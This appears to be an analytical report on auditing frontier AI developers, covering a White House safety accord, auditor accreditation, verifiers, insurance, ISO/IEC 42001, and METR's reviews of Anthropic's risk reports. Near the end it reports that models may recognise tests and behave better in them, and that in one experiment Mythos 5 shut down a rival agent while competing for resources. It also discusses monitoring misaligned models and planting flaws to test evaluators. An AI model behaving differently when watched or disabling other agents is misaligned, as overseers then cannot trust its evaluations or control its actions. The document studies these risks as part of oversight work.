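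The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December. Trump had set up this task force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House published. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
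|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the promise easier to monitor, because by New Year anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. None of the six appears to have announced one by 6 December.

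The deadlines are in an odd order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee is supposed to review compliance on the day those standards fall due. An auditor hired on 31 December would have worked for only a month by then, so the committee's first review will probably depend mostly on what managers tell it. In the wording CNA quotes, the companies only "will aim to" hold that meeting. The audit has no completion deadline, and a company that hires a firm but gives it no work until summer will still have met the hiring deadline.

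### What the accord leaves open

In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an American audit firm warns that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire 15 specialists for six months, with access to unreleased models and monitoring logs, while the other hires the consultants who designed its controls to spend two weeks reviewing their own documents. Because the accord sets no qualifications for auditors and does not define independence, both companies could announce that an independent auditor had found their controls to be working.

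Readers could spot the difference if both audit reports were public, but neither company has to publish one, and the findings go to the board. The White House accord is weaker here than the Bangladesh Accord, which required inspectors' reports to be public within six weeks. Companies can also choose what the audit covers. A company can ask its auditor about chemical threats and leave out the monitoring of agents, although agents caused the incidents that led to the signing.

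There is no penalty for failure and no agency to supervise compliance. The closest substitute is the FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the December meeting. He therefore knows what the companies promised, which could help in a case against one of them. But he helps to run the arrangement he would be suing over, and the president can dismiss him.

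### Accredited auditors

Several proposals would fill these gaps by changing who checks the auditors or who chooses them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who judges the auditor | What a lenient auditor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord as signed | Developer | Nobody | Its reputation |
| Accredited auditors | Developer | Accreditation body | Losing accreditation |
| PCAOB-style overseer | Developer | Overseer that inspects audits | Fines or a ban |
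| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Government | Losing its licence |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer | Paying claims |

Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose conflicts of interest and have their work independently reviewed, with accreditation where appropriate. The argument for this route is that it would be fast, because accreditation bodies, standards and trained auditors already exist in cybersecurity and privacy. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if customers insisted on it, as Fortune discloses beside the article.

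*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary associated with another audit firm, A-LIGN, reflects the same interest. It argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Gujarat's auditors support this argument, since they charged plants less than a proper audit cost. But a rule that keeps out cheap competitors also benefits the remaining firms financially, even if their audits are no better.

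Under accreditation, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and accreditation would probably not have exposed the fraud at PIP. There may also be few suitable auditors to accredit. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that Illinois has required an audit from a profession that does not yet exist. Desai acknowledges part of this problem, writing that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and assurance firms understand controls and evidence, but that neither skill alone qualifies someone to assess everything.

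The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, has joined with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, to pair an established accountants' report on a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Quarterly tests suit products that change every few months better than yearly visits do. The AICPA's members will sell the reports, so it too has an interest in the demand for them.

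### An overseer or licensed verifiers

Brundage and colleagues' proposal for a PCAOB-style overseer would go further than accreditation, because its inspectors could reopen a particular audit and ask whether the evidence supported the conclusion. This works only if the audit left a file to reopen. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) criticizes a pending federal bill for lacking both records made at the time of each decision and truly independent verification. If a developer first explains in December why it released a model in June, an inspector can only check whether the explanation is plausible.

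The main argument against an overseer is that it would need a law, a budget and staff who understand frontier models, most of whom can earn more working for developers. It would also be exposed to political pressure, as the PCAOB has been since the SEC replaced most of its board.

Hadfield and Clark propose private regulators, or licensed verifiers, that would have more freedom than auditors who apply an overseer's standards, because they would compete to write their own. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how far the idea has spread. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers, so bad findings would reach someone outside the company. Connecticut's new AI law lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a pilot, and their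 certificates will help companies defend themselves in court. A California bill offering a shield from liability failed.

Supporters argue that verifiers are closer to the technology than legislators and can update their standards faster. Suppose the government requires that no model give substantial help in making a biological weapon. One verifier might require two weeks of testing by biologists, while another might rely on weekly tests of the filters that block dangerous answers. If the cheaper method works as well, everyone gains from the competition. But if the government can't measure how much a model helps, developers will be drawn to the less demanding verifier, whether or not its method works. Legal protection strengthens this incentive by making an easily earned certificate more valuable.

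OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, co-wrote a paper that warns of capture, in which verifiers come to serve the companies they check, and of "regulatory moats" that protect established firms. A $5 million verification bill would be trivial for a developer with $25 billion in revenue but would take a tenth of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this burden on smaller firms by covering only the largest developers.

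In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute article, Londono (2026) prefers to let companies choose auditors who need no government licence. New kinds of evaluator could then enter the market quickly, and officials would have no list of licensed auditors from which to remove a critic. But auditors would have the same main incentive as those in Gujarat before the experiment, which was to please the companies that chose them.

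### Compulsory insurance

LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that developers would typically select and pay their licensed verifiers, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to send its own inspectors. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $12 million a year for $1 billion of cover and puts the chance of a full claim at 1 percent a year. Its expected claims are $10 million, leaving a profit of $2 million. If the developer has secretly stopped monitoring its agents and the true chance is 3 percent, expected claims are $30 million and the insurer would lose $18 million a year on average.

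This reasoning is weaker for the worst disasters. If cover is limited to $1 billion, an accident that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion, so the insurer has no financial reason to prevent the additional damage. Insurers also lack a record of past AI accidents from which to work out prices, and they might charge every developer a high premium instead of inspecting any of them. An insurer also pays only when a victim can win a claim, which is hard if nobody can trace the harm to a particular model. Nuclear insurance gives only limited support for relying on insurers, since the one that received INPO's bad reports on Peach Bottom is not known to have acted on them.

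### Writing the accord into law

The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The National Law Review suggests a statute that would require internal controls, independent assessments and a board committee, and let regulators set minimum standards for auditors' independence, methods and reports. Such a law could close every gap in the accord, including the missing penalty. It should also stay relevant longer than rules about how to build a model, because it would govern who does the checking and who is told the results.

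The objection to a statute is that it can lock in weak terms as easily as strong ones, and the companies it covers will help write it. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, the same week that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that became the FRONTIER Act. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined the blueprint provision by provision for Congress. A federal law could also override stricter state laws, including Illinois's annual audit requirement, if Congress wrote it that way.

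Bogen's criticism applies to a statute too. She argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" and points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. A law that required audits but not repairs would leave auditors unable to force changes, as INPO's inspectors were before the NRC closed Peach Bottom. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it. The next House, which will have a Democratic majority, will then decide whether to take up the idea again and whether to add mandatory fixes.

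## Accredited AI certificates and METR's review of Anthropic

The White House accord lets a developer hire either an external auditor or an external evaluator, and developers had used both kinds before signing it. Accredited audit firms certify how companies manage AI. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, has no such accreditation, but in 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk.

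### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, procedures and responsibilities through which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. A company that wants a certificate first decides which of its products and activities the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and put people in charge of it. Staff assess the risks of each AI system and, separately, its possible effects on individuals, groups and society. The company then deals with the risks, audits itself and corrects any problems.

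An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, record-keeping and information for users. A company can leave some out if it justifies this in writing. The standard sets no maximum level of risk, so each company decides how much it will accept.

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that, before each new model is released, biologists will test whether it could help someone make weapons. If the certificate covers the framework, an auditor might pick two of last year's models and ask for the test records and the signed release approvals. The auditor would not repeat the tests or judge whether the biologists' questions were hard enough. If the company left the framework out of the certified management system, the auditor would have no reason to ask about the tests.

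Certifiers of AI management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, as food safety certifiers do, and since July 2025 ISO/IEC 42006 has set additional requirements for them. Their audit teams must understand AI and its risks as well as auditing, and allow enough time for the organisation's size and complexity. National accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to judge certifiers. But a team can meet this standard without being able to assess whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because its job is to audit how the organisation is managed.

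Several frontier developers hold certificates. In January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, Anthropic announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified its AI management system. Schellman also certified Amazon's cloud business for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. The firm Mastermind certified Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, and Google has a certificate for AI products in Google Cloud.

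Amazon's certificate covers how Amazon runs Bedrock, so it is not evidence about how Anthropic trained the Claude models that Amazon sells there. Each certified developer chose and paid its certifier and received the audit report, while the public sees little more than the certificate. A developer that seriously fails an audit can lose its certificate but can keep selling its models.

Schellman is the firm led by Avani Desai, so this critic of the accord's auditor requirement had already certified one of its six signatories.

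### AIUC-1 and quarterly testing

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. AIUC also arranges insurance for agents, so it has some financial reason to find out which ones fail.

The joint offering with the American accountants' institute pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's controls meet the institute's criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The more demanding type of SOC 2 report covers how well the controls worked over several months.

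If a bank uses an agent to answer customers' questions, the accountant preparing the SOC 2 report might check that only authorised staff can change the agent's instructions. For AIUC-1, testers might try to trick the agent into revealing another customer's balance. The testers return every quarter, according to Desai. If the company updates the agent every two weeks, it makes about six updates between tests.

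AIUC-1 also requires safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and weapons development, but testers examine the finished agent with those safeguards in place. They learn little about what the underlying model could do without them, or about more powerful models that the model's developer uses internally. The bank's agent could pass every quarterly test even if the developer had skipped all the tests in its own safety framework.

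### Anthropic's claim that risk was low

METR's work covers questions that these certificates leave out. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section assesses the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2, and raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low".

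Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in all situations without Anthropic having noticed. It relies on monitoring and other controls in case it is wrong, but calls these controls only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from a model with such undetected misalignment.

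As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being severely misaligned, such a model has a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe covertly, and the controls have a 40 percent chance of failing to stop it. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If the next model is more capable and the second figure rises to 50 percent, the risk becomes one in 100, even though Anthropic's training and monitoring are as good as before.

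### METR's answer

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers describe their assessment as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models or inspect the monitoring themselves for this review.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. But METR based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In the example above, that means relying mainly on the 1 percent, the figure most likely to change with the next model.

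Jurkovic and colleagues also found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that the methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May 2026, when it reviewed an earlier report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds up their work. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only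 because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Anyone could have criticised the survey if Anthropic had published enough about it, but finding the miscounted answer required access to the underlying answers. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review seems to have led to a correction. No rule requires Anthropic to do more than revise its report when METR finds its evidence inadequate.

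### What METR could publish

Anthropic gave METR different access and different publishing rights at different times:

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Two reports on automated research, 5 November | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
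| Embedded team, announced on 15 October | Internal systems, on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, but could require redactions in narrow categories |

Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, and METR made only minor changes to wording and method after seeing the company's comments. But a review that Anthropic vetoed would not have been published, so readers cannot be sure that the published reviews are typical.

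Anthropic heavily redacted the November work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

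Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The models improved about as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation, and its best guess was that AI itself was responsible for much of the speed-up. METR acknowledged that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and that its staff disagreed about some of the findings.

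Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the danger. His argument is plausible, since anything that explains the speed-up could help another developer copy it. It also suits Anthropic commercially, as McCandlish acknowledged, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

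METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, directly concerns Anthropic's safety framework. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The August report had also updated that threshold. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could check that Anthropic had a procedure for comparing models with the threshold. Judging whether a model had crossed it took weeks of work with internal data, and the conclusion was still uncertain.

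### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can justify. The auditor gets more access and more time at each higher level.

At AAL-1, an auditor spends a limited period on a particular system and relies heavily on information the company provides. The paper calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word, and examines the company as a whole. The auditor might interview staff and read records of release decisions, as well as test the model.

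At AAL-3 the auditor takes still less for granted. At AAL-4 the auditor checks continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company. If a developer kept an undisclosed model for its own use, an auditor at AAL-1 would probably never learn of it. An auditor at AAL-4 would need a way to account for the company's computing power without relying on its records, which nobody can yet do. Brundage and colleagues consider both AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

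An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate falls short of AAL-1 because the auditor doesn't verify claims about a model's safety. It does cover management across the whole company, which AAL-2 would also require. METR's October review also falls short of AAL-1, since METR read Anthropic's report but did no testing for the review. The November work used internal data and interviews, so it is closer to AAL-2, but it focused on one risk. None of the three could rule out deception by the company.

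The paper also recommends that audit findings expire once their assumptions no longer hold. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. METR's October judgement concerned models from mid-July, 14 weeks before METR published it.

The scale's co-authors include three people from METR and two from AIUC, and Brundage runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes this kind of auditing. Most of them would benefit if developers adopted the recommendations, although the paper states that being an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

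### Who pays METR, and what it depends on

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units by which developers charge for model use. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It therefore doesn't depend on fees from developers, whereas Gujarat's auditors depended on fees from the plants they audited.

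But Anthropic chose METR and can stop working with it, so METR risks losing the kind of access it needed to write the November reports. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they audit as having a conflict of interest.

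The objection about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank can't send its examiners away, and their agency can punish the bank. The objection about closeness has more evidence against it. A reviewer trying to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have done all that METR did. METR found Anthropic's report inadequate, thought a warning threshold had plausibly been passed, and published an awkward finding about the company's pace shortly before its planned stock market debut.

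### Promises to embed evaluators

In his 12 September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei asked every frontier developer to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would also expand outside access.

The terms took longer to settle. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that includes METR, had already written and published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum terms for access,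 transparency and independence but does not bind developers.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal the redacted material.

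CNA describes this as the highest of three tiers. At the lowest, an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report at this tier. At the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is at the top tier, and it did its October review under older terms that gave it far less access.

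### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. Korbak was the outside investigators' main technical contact.

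OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, but gave this reason only orally and without details. Balesni said that OpenAI complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations and implied a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denied. Wang said that OpenAI cited access to an executive's email, and that this access remained from earlier work because the IT department had not removed it. All three considered the reasons pretexts. In posts that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes, Korbak blamed the dismissal on months of warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

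OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

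OpenAI has not published its evidence, and employers often have legal and privacy reasons not to, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The commentator thezvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but that is stronger evidence of the company's reputation than of what happened.

Whichever account is true, the case could make employees less candid with evaluators, because those who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure what they may say. California's SB 53 offers limited help because it doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators. A written rule on what staff may share, like the one Anthropic announced a week later, would protect both the employee and the company's secrets. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and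 was committed to embedding them.

### Why tests may not predict behaviour in use

Even an evaluator with full access and frank colleagues must rely on tests that may not show how a model behaves in use. Anthropic's August report lists several reasons for this among its limitations. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and behave better in them. Some misalignment may appear only in situations that no test reproduces. Capabilities and tendencies may also change suddenly as models grow.

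Rare behaviour is difficult to catch even if a model treats tests like real work. If an evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no misconduct, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. At a million sessions a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 3,000 cases of misconduct daily. If the model can tell that it is in a test, the evaluator can't infer even that limit for real use.

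The test setting also matters. ITmedia describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this behavior.

### What an accreditor could assess now

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to show that their methods are sound. No evaluator can yet do this for tests of whether a model would deceive its developer, so an accreditor that certified such a test would be approving an unvalidated method.

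An accreditor could still check whether the evaluating organisation discloses its funding and personal ties. It could also check whether the organisation's reports specify what evaluators saw, for how long, and who could veto or redact the text. Security is another possible check, and it matters more as evaluators gain access to developers' secrets. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

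An accreditor could also measure an evaluator's skill directly by having it test a set of models, some with hidden flaws planted by researchers. Anthropic already trains some models badly on purpose to test whether its checks detect the problem. Suppose an accreditor gives an evaluator 20 models, ten of them with planted flaws, and the evaluator flags eight of the flawed models and three of the sound ones. In (p − q) × C > G, p is then 0.8 and q is 0.3. An evaluator that flagged all 20 would catch every flaw, but p − q would be zero because its warnings wouldn't distinguish flawed models from sound ones.

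Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, so a good score would not guarantee that an evaluator would catch a real flaw. A poor score would be more informative, since an evaluator that misses planted flaws is unlikely to do better with subtler ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for different specialties. An organisation could then earn recognition for testing biological capabilities, where experts can check many of the answers, long before anyone could earn it for detecting deception.
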